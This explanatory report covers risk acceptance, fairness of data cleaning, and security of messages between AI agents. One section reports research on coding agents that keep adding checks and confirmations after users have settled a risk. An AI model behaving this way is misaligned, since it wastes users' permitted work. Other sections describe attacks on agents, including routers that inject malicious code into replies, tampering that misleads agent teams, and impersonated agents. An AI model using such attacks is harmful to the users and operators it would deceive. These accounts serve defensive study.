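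Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, so its members focus on the technology, either racing to build it or trying to slow it down. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to limit the use of AI. Kapoor and colleagues think slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They hold this view because they expect people and organisations to take time to change, however fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

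People who accept a risk can still prepare for it. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts down its computers for ten days, at a cost of $1 million a day. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If tested backups let the hospital recover in one day, the expected loss falls to $100,000, though the chance of an attack stays the same. The backups also work whether or not the attackers used AI, and whichever model they used. In the terms used here, resilience is mitigation by the people who might suffer the harm, and it allows them to accept a higher chance of an attack.

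Resilience helps much less with irreversible harms. Backups can restore a hospital's records but not the privacy of patients whose records attackers publish, and no amount of preparation would help people recover from a permanent loss of control over AI. Resilience also costs money, and developers who rely on society to absorb failures may leave other people to pay for it.

### Excess precautions in coding agents

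Acceptance is also difficult in practice because people and machines often keep adding precautions after someone has settled the matter. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in AI agents that write software. In 18,922 records of developers using such agents, the researchers found 5,574 segments in which an agent had guarded against a risk more than the evidence warranted. They identified 44 recurring situations in these segments and turned them into 200 pairs of tasks using 50 open-source projects.

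The two tasks in a pair differ by a single fact, which determines how the agent should treat a risk. In one pair, the agent has to change a version number in two files, and only one of the instructions includes the fact that the number is final for the release. If the user has said this, the agent doesn't need to ask for confirmation. The added facts describe the situation and are never direct instructions about what not to do.

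Luo and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI three times on each of the 400 tasks, for 9,600 runs. Another AI agent judged whether each run included the precaution that the deciding fact made unnecessary. The agent agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 runs set aside to check its judgments.

| Response | What the deciding fact establishes | Runs with the precaution, fact absent | Runs with the precaution, fact present |
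|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The failure can't happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Transfer | Someone or something else handles the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Mitigation | How much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| Acceptance | The user has decided to bear the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Even when the fact was present, the models took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, and Claude Opus 5, a more capable model, had the highest. Across the eight models, task success did not correlate significantly with the rate of unnecessary precautions. Ordinary tests would miss most of the problem, because the models still completed the task correctly in 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions.

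The mitigation figures are the best evidence here for stating a limit. When the instruction specified how much checking was enough, extra checking fell by about two-thirds. Without a limit, the agents kept repeating and widening their checks. Stating that another party would handle a risk made almost no difference. The comparison between responses isn't quite fair, though, because the facts about mitigation and acceptance were in the instruction, while most of those about avoidance and transfer were in the project's files, where an agent could more easily overlook them.

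Developers also disliked unnecessary precautions. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 successful runs on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had labelled them. Runs with unnecessary precautions averaged 2.58, compared with 3.85 for the others. The developers would have used the output unchanged in 38% of runs with unnecessary precautions and 78% of runs without them. Excess mitigation lowered ratings the most, by 1.55 points. All the developers came from one region, so developers elsewhere might object less to these precautions.

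These results are weak evidence about serious harms. Most of the tasks involve ordinary software faults, such as a broken test or a missing backup of a file that the agent can regenerate, and an extra check wastes a few minutes. But if one check in 10,000 prevented a $1 million loss, each would be worth $100 on average, and skipping them to please a developer would be foolish. The measure of unnecessary precautions also counts only excess, so an agent that never checked anything would score perfectly on it. Experts confirmed every deciding fact in advance, so the study can't show what an agent would do if, for example, a file it had deleted without a backup turned out to be impossible to regenerate.

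## Does cleaning training data make decisions fairer?

A company needs to know how much risk a measure removes before it can sensibly accept the rest. The usual measure against discrimination is data cleaning, because a model may copy any unfairness in the past decisions it learns from. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment agency whose records favour white men for board positions. A model trained on those records would continue to favour white men.

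Cleaning training data makes decisions fairer in some cases. One method, reweighting, has done fairly well in tests, usually with little loss of accuracy. Repairing errors in the records has done much worse, and no form of cleaning is likely to help much if the model is predicting the wrong thing.

### Four kinds of cleaning

People use the term for four quite different operations, and each can reach a different cause of bias.

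| Operation | Cause of bias it can reach | Cause it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing errors and missing values | Records that are wrong or incomplete more often for one group | Accurate records of unfair decisions |
| Reweighting or resampling groups | Past outcomes that favoured one group; too few examples of another | A model that predicts the wrong thing |
| Removing protected traits and their stand-ins | Direct use of sex, ethnicity or another protected trait | Remaining details that reveal the trait |
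| Filtering text used to train language models | Slurs and openly prejudiced text | Associations spread through ordinary text |

Removing the protected trait, the most obvious step, often achieves little. A model trained without applicants' ethnicity can still use a postcode that reveals it, which Kamiran and Calders call the redlining effect. Amazon's engineers had the same problem with their hiring tool. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which models trained without the trait were about as unfair as models trained with it. Removing the trait may not satisfy the law either. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, for example, also forbids treating people worse because of a characteristic that people of their sex generally have.

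A developer can also delete the stand-ins, but they often carry useful information. A postcode may indicate both an applicant's ethnicity and the length of their commute, and deleting it removes both.

Filtering text is harder still, because nobody can read everything that goes into a language model. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a huge collection of web pages whose makers had removed every page containing a banned word. They found that this filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including inoffensive pages that mentioned gay people. Filtering out offensive text can therefore leave a model with less text about minorities to learn from.

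### How reweighting works

Suppose an employer's records cover 100 applicants, and it hired 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. Reweighting leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others during training. Each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

w(group, outcome) = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome)

P(group) × P(outcome) is the share of applicants who would have a given combination of sex and hiring outcome if the two were unrelated. P(group, outcome) is the share who actually have it. Half the applicants are men and the employer hired 40% of all applicants, so hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the records if hiring were unrelated to sex. They make up 30%, so each hired man's record gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67.

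| Combination | Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 20 out of 50, or 40%, for both sexes. During training, a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as the same mistake about a hired man.

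For training methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders copy some records and delete others until each combination has the right number, choosing the records either at random or from the borderline cases. They also propose a more drastic method called massaging, which changes the recorded decisions. Here it would relabel 10 rejected women as hired and 10 hired men as rejected, starting with those closest to the borderline. Researchers still use reweighting and both kinds of resampling, which are the three bias treatments in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), a study of what rejected people would have to change to get a different decision.

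The formula assumes that hiring should have been unrelated to sex, so it treats the whole gap between 60% and 20% as bias. That is right if the employer simply preferred men. But if the job legally requires a licence that 45 of the men and only 30 of the women had, that requirement explains part of the gap, and the weights remove that part too.

Reweighting also treats each hiring decision as correct. A woman whom the employer rejected unfairly still serves as an example of someone to reject, only with three-quarters of the normal weight. If the employer hired women only when they were much better than the men, doubling the weight of the 10 women it hired mostly trains the model to select outstanding applicants, and does much less to help it select the good but unremarkable women whom the employer turned away.

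Kamiran and Calders also calculated how much accuracy is lost by narrowing the gap between the groups. They start with a model that reproduces the recorded decisions perfectly and keep the overall hiring rate fixed. If the two groups are the same size, narrowing the gap by one percentage point lowers accuracy by at least half a point. Closing the 40-point gap therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points, because the model's decisions must differ from the employer's for 10 women and 10 men.

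However, "accuracy" here means agreement with the employer's old decisions. If the employer was wrong about those 20 people, the model has improved. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) therefore argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that researchers should remove the bias from the data before measuring either fairness or accuracy, and that the two may then rise together. The argument is sound, but somebody has to decide what unbiased data would look like, and they can't work that out from the records.

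### Why a model can't be fair in every way

Reweighting is meant to equalize hiring rates, which is only one idea of fairness. The common measures of fairness use different criteria, as the example of a bank loan shows.

| Measure | What must be the same for both groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants who get a loan |
| Equal opportunity | The share of reliable borrowers who get a loan |
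| Predictive parity | The share of approved borrowers who repay |
| Calibration | The share of people with a given score who would repay |

In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some of these aims conflict, as did Alexandra Chouldechova, working separately. Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups and lends only to those with a high score. In both groups, 80% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score would repay, so the scores are calibrated.

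| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, 40 of whom would repay | 20 people, 16 of whom would repay |
| Low score | 50 people, 10 of whom would repay | 80 people, 16 of whom would repay |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unreliable borrowers approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

A score means the same thing in both groups, yet the bank refuses 50% of the reliable borrowers in group B and only 20% of those in group A. To bring group B's figure down to 20%, it would have to approve about 10 of the 16 reliable borrowers with low scores. It can't tell which people with low scores are reliable, so it would have to approve 48 of all 80. Only 38% of its borrowers in group B would then repay, compared with 80% in group A.

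A cleverer model wouldn't escape the problem unless it were perfect. Chouldechova derived it from a formula that holds for any group:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who would repay. PPV is the share of approved borrowers who repay, FNR is the share of reliable borrowers the bank refuses, and FPR is the share of unreliable borrowers it approves. Suppose the bank achieved a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. FPR must then be 20% in group A, where p is 50%, and about 9% in group B, where p is 32%. The two FPRs can match only if the groups have the same base rate or the model makes no mistakes.

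Cleaning can equalise the base rates in the training data but not among future applicants. Leininger and colleagues reply that fairness measures should agree on data from a "fair world", where bias hasn't created the difference between groups. This reply is most convincing for hiring records, because the employer's own prejudice may have produced the gap. It is less convincing for loans, because people in group B will have to repay out of their current income, even if past discrimination explains why they have less money.

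A bank or employer has to choose which kind of error it most wants to equalise between groups before it can say whether cleaning has worked. Two teams could test the same model trained on the cleaned data and reach opposite verdicts if they compared different kinds of error.

### What happens when software repairs the errors

Bad records affect some groups more than others. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) found that in a widely used dataset on American incomes, a person's native country is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Many researchers delete incomplete records, which here would remove a larger share of the non-white people. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that both deleting such records and modifying them, for example by filling the gaps, can bias the sample.

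Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, tested common repairs on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They evaluated 26,400 models trained on repaired or unrepaired versions of the data and compared the results for each group. For missing values, they compared filling the gaps with deleting the incomplete training records. The table gives the share of test configurations in which a repair made a statistically significant difference, with groups defined by a single trait such as sex.

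| Repair | Accuracy: better / worse | Equal opportunity: better / worse | Predictive parity: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | 44% / 13% | 15% / 37% | 31% / 22% |
| Replacing extreme values with typical ones | 22% / 48% | 4% / 49% | 15% / 24% |
| Reversing labels that look mistaken | 62% / 24% | 81% / 5% | 33% / 48% |

Replacing extreme values was the worst cleaning method. It often reduced accuracy as well as fairness, probably in part because software flags unusual but correct values as errors. The detection rule that most often reduced fairness also flagged a large share of the records, many of them probably correct. Such a rule would flag a caretaker who really does work 80 hours a week, and the repair would replace his hours with a more typical number.

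Reversing labels suspected of being wrong gave the best results on equal opportunity and the worst on predictive parity, so a team that checked only one measure would be misled. The results also depended on how the groups were defined. When Guha and colleagues compared people with two disadvantages to people with none, such as Black women to white men, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 52% of configurations and worsened it in only 6%.

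In the study, at least one repair left fairness no worse for 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, trait, type of error and fairness measure, and at least one improved it for 23. But developers usually choose a repair by its effect on accuracy, so they could easily pick one that makes decisions less fair without noticing. Guha and colleagues also had no correct version of the data to compare with, so they could measure how a repair changed a model's decisions but not whether it made the records more accurate.

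### How well reweighting does

In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) combined error repair with reweighting. They planted malicious examples and duplicate records in the American income data and in a German credit dataset, then removed them with standard software. They compared women with men in the income data and age groups in the credit data. Their fairness score is the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, so a score of 1 means the rates are equal.

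| Cleaning steps, in order | Income: accuracy | Income: fairness | Credit: accuracy | Credit: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 0.05 | 62.8% | 0.65 |
| Remove malicious examples | 79.1% | 0.10 | 66.7% | 0.76 |
| Remove duplicates | 71.9% | 0.05 | 58.5% | 0.72 |
| Reweight | 73.1% | 0.40 | 61.4% | 1.01 |
| Reweight, then remove both | 78.6% | 0.38 | 66.2% | 0.83 |
| Remove both, then reweight | 78.0% | 0.68 | 65.7% | 0.87 |

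Removing the malicious examples improved accuracy the most, and reweighting improved fairness the most. Removing duplicates alone brought no improvement on the income data and made the credit model less accurate.

The order of the steps made a large difference on the income data, and the example of the 100 job applicants shows why. Suppose 10 of the 20 records of rejected men are duplicates. If the employer has already calculated the weights, deleting those 10 leaves hired men with a weighted total of 20 and rejected men with 15, so the men's hiring rate rises to 57% while the women's stays at 40%. If the employer deletes the duplicates before calculating the weights, both rates are 44%.

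Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, applying 17 methods to eight prediction tasks with seven types of model and repeating each combination 50 times. Some of the methods clean the data, while others change the training process or adjust the finished model's decisions. On average, the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced performance, such as accuracy, in 53%. In a quarter of the runs, they made both fairness and performance worse.

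Reweighting was among the better methods and reduced performance least often, in 27% of cases. In 77% of runs it improved fairness with no loss of performance, or with a smaller loss than a crude baseline that overwrites some of the model's predictions at random. It made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that reweighting does well because it doesn't change people's details or outcomes, and so adds no new errors. Disguising information about the protected trait improved fairness most often, but it badly damaged performance in 89% of cases.

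*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a more recent benchmark, also favours reweighting, which improved group fairness in all three of its datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the scores describe the processed data, where the formula makes the weighted outcomes equal by design, as it did for the 100 applicants. A model trained on that data may still treat the groups differently.

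Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, chose weights by testing the decisions of models trained with them, rather than by using the formula. They began with random sets of weights, trained a model with each, and kept the sets that gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. They then mixed and slightly altered those sets and repeated the process. On 11 datasets, the evolved weights often balanced accuracy and fairness better than either the formula's weights or equal weights. The advantage was clearest for demographic parity and weaker for a measure based on wrongful refusals. Weights that balance the data evidently do not always produce the fairest model.

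*The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that randomly discarding records to even out the outcomes in the data, a routine step in many projects, may have undesired effects on fairness.

Too much of this research relies on the same few datasets. One of them uses income data from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, which isn't a decision any employer or bank makes. Guha and colleagues think researchers should stop using this dataset. Chen and colleagues wanted to test working systems instead but couldn't, because companies rarely release their code or data.

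### When the data are right and the target is wrong

The best-known audit of a working system found a fault that none of the four operations would have removed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, and data on the patients' later health and medical costs. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

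At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The software didn't use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, and did so about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. So Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

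Correcting errors in the cost records wouldn't have helped, since the recorded costs were accurate. Removing race wouldn't have helped either, because race was never an input. Reweighting the data might have raised some Black patients' scores, but the model would still have ranked patients by expected cost instead of by how sick they were.

Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three new models on the same patients, each to predict something different.

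| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters only if the aim is to save money. Human review had corrected little of the problem. Doctors could use their own judgment about many of the patients, but Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

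Hiring software may have a similar fault if it predicts ratings given by prejudiced supervisors. If a system has a good purpose, choosing a better target for it to predict may make its decisions fairer than any amount of data cleaning would, but a better target won't fix a system whose purpose is unjust.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Most of these studies are about models that an organisation trains on its own table of records. An employer that uses a general language model to read résumés has no such table to clean, because another company trained the model on a vast amount of text. The employer can change only the instructions or the résumés.

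Instructing language models to avoid bias seemed to work in early tests. Researchers at Lehigh University reported in 2024 that models recommended denying mortgages to Black applicants more often than to otherwise identical white applicants, and that this instruction largely removed the difference. Similar warnings reduced bias in simple hiring tests.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to make the hiring tests more realistic. They gave language models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. Without details about the company, the four freely downloadable models showed a racial difference in interview rates of less than two percentage points. The researchers then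 added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model's difference rose from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed differences of 6 to 9 points.

The bias consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity slogans in the company descriptions caused it, but removing them made little difference. Filtering prejudiced text out of the training data may not fix this bias, because such a filter would target the opposite one, and nobody has shown which part of the training is responsible. Other studies disagree about the size of the bias. Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study that included job descriptions and locations and found differences of only one or two points.

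Removing names from résumés didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can also indicate prestige or region. But a correction aimed only at race removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

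That correction changes the model while it runs. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers separately for texts about Black people and texts about white people, then used the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race. They did the same for sex. As the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This usually cut the bias to less than one point, and always to less than 2.5 points. On a general knowledge test, three of the four models lost about one point or less, and the other lost 3.7.

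For this kind of bias, changing the model's internal workings looks more promising than cleaning its inputs. But an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't make that change itself. The study also covers only two races and two sexes, and its exact figures may no longer apply because the companies have since replaced the models.

The models' explanations for their decisions did not help detect the bias. In one test, changing the applicant's apparent race or sex reversed a model's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer therefore has to compare the decisions themselves to find the bias.

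### What an audit would have to measure

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. These audits mainly compare how often a tool selects people from each group. A tool that chose men on merit and women at random could select both at the same rate, so the audit wouldn't reveal that it was rejecting some of the best women.

A better test would randomly assign new applicants to the original model or the one trained on cleaned data and follow what happened to them. Comparing the year before cleaning with the year after could mislead, because the applicants or the jobs may have changed. The auditor would need to know each applicant's group, which many employers don't record, and to choose the fairness measure in advance.

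The hardest part is assessing the people the software rejects, because the employer never sees how well they would have done the job. The employer could interview a random sample of them, using interviewers who don't know what the software decided. A bank could make small loans to a few of the applicants it would normally refuse. Obermeyer and colleagues had an easier task because patients who did not get extra care still had medical records.

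The test would also have to be large. If the original model rejects 20% of qualified women and the cleaned one rejects 15%, the auditor would need about 900 qualified women in each half of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one applicant in 20 is a qualified woman, that means 36,000 applicants in total. Few employers could run such a test alone, but recruitment platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed could do it easily because they handle hundreds of millions of profiles.

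## Does encrypting the messages between AI agents prevent harm?

Security experts routinely recommend encryption for multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents exchange messages to do a task. Encryption works well against outsiders on the network who try to read or change those messages. But many systems send messages through a service that decrypts them on the way, and encryption doesn't protect them inside that service. It also doesn't prevent harm from the messages that are already wrong or malicious when sent, as some are.

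### Three protections for one message

Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent sends this order to a supplier's sales agent: "Deliver 40 boxes of gloves to 12 Mill Road and charge account 7731." An outsider might read the account number, change the address or send a false order in the clinic's name. Each of these threats requires a different protection.

| Protection | How it works | What it gives the clinic and supplier | What it leaves |
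|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The sender scrambles the order so that only someone with the right key can read it | Secrecy | Anyone who holds the key can read the order |
| Authentication | Each agent proves its identity, for example with a certificate | Proof of who is at the other end | An attacker may control the genuine agent |
| Digital signature | The sender computes a code from the order and a private key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key | Proof that nobody has changed the order | The order may have been wrong when the agent signed it |

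An attacker could also record a signed order and send it again the next day. The signature would still be valid, so the clinic would get another 40 boxes. To prevent this, the clinic's agent can include an order number and the time in the signed text, and the supplier can reject repeats.

People often call all of this "encryption". A consultancy's list of security principles, reproduced in RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, describes encryption as protecting data from being "read or altered". This loose usage is understandable because TLS, the standard encryption between two directly connected computers, combines several protections. As *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains, the two computers first agree on which methods to use, and the server usually proves its identity with a certificate. The computers then establish a shared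 secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send. Someone watching the clinic's Wi-Fi would see only scrambled data, and if they altered it, the receiving computer would detect the change and reject the data.

### Why TLS doesn't protect a message from a gateway

TLS protects a connection between two computers, but a message between agents may travel over more than one. Suppose the clinic and the supplier use a gateway, a service that passes messages between them. The clinic's agent sends the order to the gateway over one TLS connection. The gateway decrypts the order, checks that the clinic is a customer, encrypts the order again and sends it to the supplier over a second.

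Both connections are secure, but the gateway has the whole order in plain text. If the gateway changes the address, the supplier's agent will receive a properly encrypted order for the wrong address, and TLS will not detect the change.

Developers of AI agents often place a similar service, called a router, between an agent and the companies that provide its models, so that they can reach many models through one service. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks who sent a request, chooses an account with a model provider, adds that account's password, forwards the request and records the usage for billing. The router has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so it can read the text by design. Downloads of one template for building routers had reached 1.25 million, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

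Some routers abuse this access. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They sent requests through these routers and planted passwords and a cryptocurrency key as bait.

| What the router did | Routers, out of 428 |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
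| Used planted cloud passwords | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with the planted key | 1 |

About 2% of the routers altered replies, which is alarming for software that acts on those replies automatically. A coding agent, for example, may run a command on the developer's own computer as soon as it arrives. Two routers also used tricks to avoid detection, so a short test may miss some malicious ones. But these were cheap or free routers, and a large company's gateway supplier may be much more trustworthy. The study covers only traffic between agents and models. Messages between two agents can pass through the same kind of router, but nobody has measured how often anyone alters them there.

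The clinic could solve most of the problem by having its agent sign the order before sending it. The gateway could still read, delay or discard the order, but the supplier would detect any change. Encrypting the order end to end, so that only the supplier's agent could decrypt it, would also hide the account number from the gateway. But end-to-end encryption can prevent an operator from monitoring its own agents.

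To protect an agent that uses a router, the model provider would have to sign its replies. Liu and colleagues report that no provider enforces this kind of protection. They tested three defences that developers can use without the provider's help: blocking actions that break a fixed policy, screening replies for anything unusual, and keeping a log that nobody can rewrite. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside protected hardware whose software outsiders can check.

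### The case for protecting agents' messages

The best-known recommendation comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks. Its December 2025 list of ten risks for AI agents includes "insecure inter-agent communication" as the seventh. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides about the list, attributes this risk to a lack of encryption, authentication or checks on what messages mean. Attackers can then alter messages, resend old ones or change what a group of agents is trying to do.

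Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, gives the example of an attacker who copies the public description of a real agent and registers a fake one. Other agents accept it and send it their instructions. Encryption alone wouldn't help, because the agents would have a secure connection to the wrong agent. He recommends signing messages and having both sides prove their identity.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two protocols as dominant in agent communication. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data, and Google introduced the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents with one another. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* explains that each agent under A2A publishes an Agent Card, which lists its name, its skills and how other agents must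 prove their identity to it. Identity requirements can therefore differ between agents.

A card also doesn't prove what it says, since anyone can write one. Tyk's *A2A security* advises against trusting a card unless it is signed by someone the reader recognises. Tyk and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, but this advice follows from how the cards work. Sotiropoulos describes systems for establishing agents' identity as still immature.

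OWASP's evidence that such attacks happen is weaker than its evidence for other risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that false messages have "misdirected entire clusters" of agents and that the ten risks aren't theoretical. They name an example for six of the ten, but none for this one. By 2026 OWASP had linked real incidents or known software flaws to nearly every category, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Most of those incidents involved prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in content), which encryption doesn't stop.

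### What happens when someone alters the messages

Experiments show that tampering with messages between agents can do serious damage. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) built teams of agents to answer science questions and write programs, then altered only the messages that one agent in each team received. The attacks misled the whole team in more than 40% of attempts in every setting and more than 70% in most. Attempts to get a team to add harmful code to a program succeeded at least 73% of the time. Changing the answer to a multiple-choice question was harder, perhaps because the other agents could more easily notice the change.

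In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with other models and their own version of the attacker, and their results varied far more. On multiple-choice questions, the attack succeeded in 1.4% to 89.8% of attempts, depending on how they connected the agents. Test results for one team of agents are therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable another team is.

Lun and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no private keys. The sending agent sends one message by five routes, such as different gateways. Three routes carry the full message and its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The other two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes deliver the same hash. An attacker on one route can alter the message and compute a matching hash, but the other four routes will still deliver the original hash,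 so the receiver will reject the altered message.

In a test with a commercial model, attacks succeeded 90% of the time on one set of programming problems and 100% on another without the defence. With the defence, none succeeded as long as attackers controlled fewer than half the routes. In a separate test, all the attacks succeeded once attackers controlled three of the five routes. Lun and colleagues point out that both results follow from the design, so the tests mainly show that the software works as intended.

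The defence is useful only if the routes are independent. In the tests, all five routes shared one backend, so the results couldn't show whether different gateways would fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that attackers can alter a message |
|---|---|
| One route | 10% |
| Five routes through one company | 10% |
| Five routes through three companies (two, two and one) | 2.8% |
| Five routes through five companies | 0.9% |

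Five routes through one company are no better than one route. Using five companies cuts the risk of alteration by more than 90%, but it makes the message less secret. Three companies receive the full message, so unless the sender encrypts it first, the chance that a hostile company can read it rises from 10% to 27%.

Having another model check each message for signs of tampering was less attractive because it used 35 times as much model text in the commercial test and, in some other tests, blocked more than 40% of harmless outputs. Lun and colleagues didn't compare their method with digital signatures, which would detect changes even if every route were hostile. They argue that storing and replacing private keys is a burden, and that agents tend to leak secrets. These are fair objections for agents that meet once on the open internet. But signatures look like the better choice for the clinic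 and its supplier, because they could exchange keys when they sign their contract, and ordinary software could hold the keys where the model can't see them.

Neither method helps if an attacker controls the sending agent. A hijacked purchasing agent could order 4,000 boxes, sign the order correctly and send identical copies by all five routes.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Even when encryption works perfectly, it doesn't hide the size or timing of messages. A longer message produces more encrypted data, and many AI services send their answers a few words at a time, so someone watching the connection can record the size of each piece and the time between pieces.

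Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, and mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained software to recognise the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 models, it scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms. Scores were lowest for Amazon's models, at 71% to 78%.

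McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what a government or internet provider could detect if 100 conversations were on the topic and a million were not. For 17 models, they projected that it could identify 5 to 20 of the 100 people discussing the topic without a single false alarm.

The software may well raise false alarms, though. If it wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 10,000, a test with 11,700 of them would still have about a 31% chance of finding no false alarms. Among a million conversations, the same error rate would produce about 100 false alarms, far more than the number of correct identifications. The technique may still be good enough for deciding whom to investigate, and innocent people could suffer if a government used it that way.

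Adding random data, sending words in larger groups and inserting dummy traffic made the technique less effective, but none stopped it completely. The researchers tested conversations between people and models. Agents' messages may be easier or harder to identify, since agents often use fixed formats and send whole messages at once. Encryption also doesn't hide which computers are communicating. If a clinic's agent often contacts a cancer laboratory's agent just after a particular patient's visits, an observer may be able to guess that the patient might have cancer without reading the messages.

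### Teams of agents that fail without an attacker

Teams of agents also make many mistakes on their own. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agents working together in seven popular software frameworks. Encryption does not address any of the three broad groups of failures they identified from a close analysis of 150 records: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

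In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents tell one another. They ran 7,300 tasks in which teams of agents discussed questions about medicine, finance, programming and other subjects. The teams got 3,543 wrong, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that involved more than one round of discussion.

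Agents failed to correct errors in 94.9% of those discussions and made a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. For example, one agent might abandon the right answer after seeing that the others disagreed. Part of the first figure is true almost by definition, because a team that makes a mistake and ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct it. But in a sample of 500 successful discussions, 91.2% also contained at least one error.

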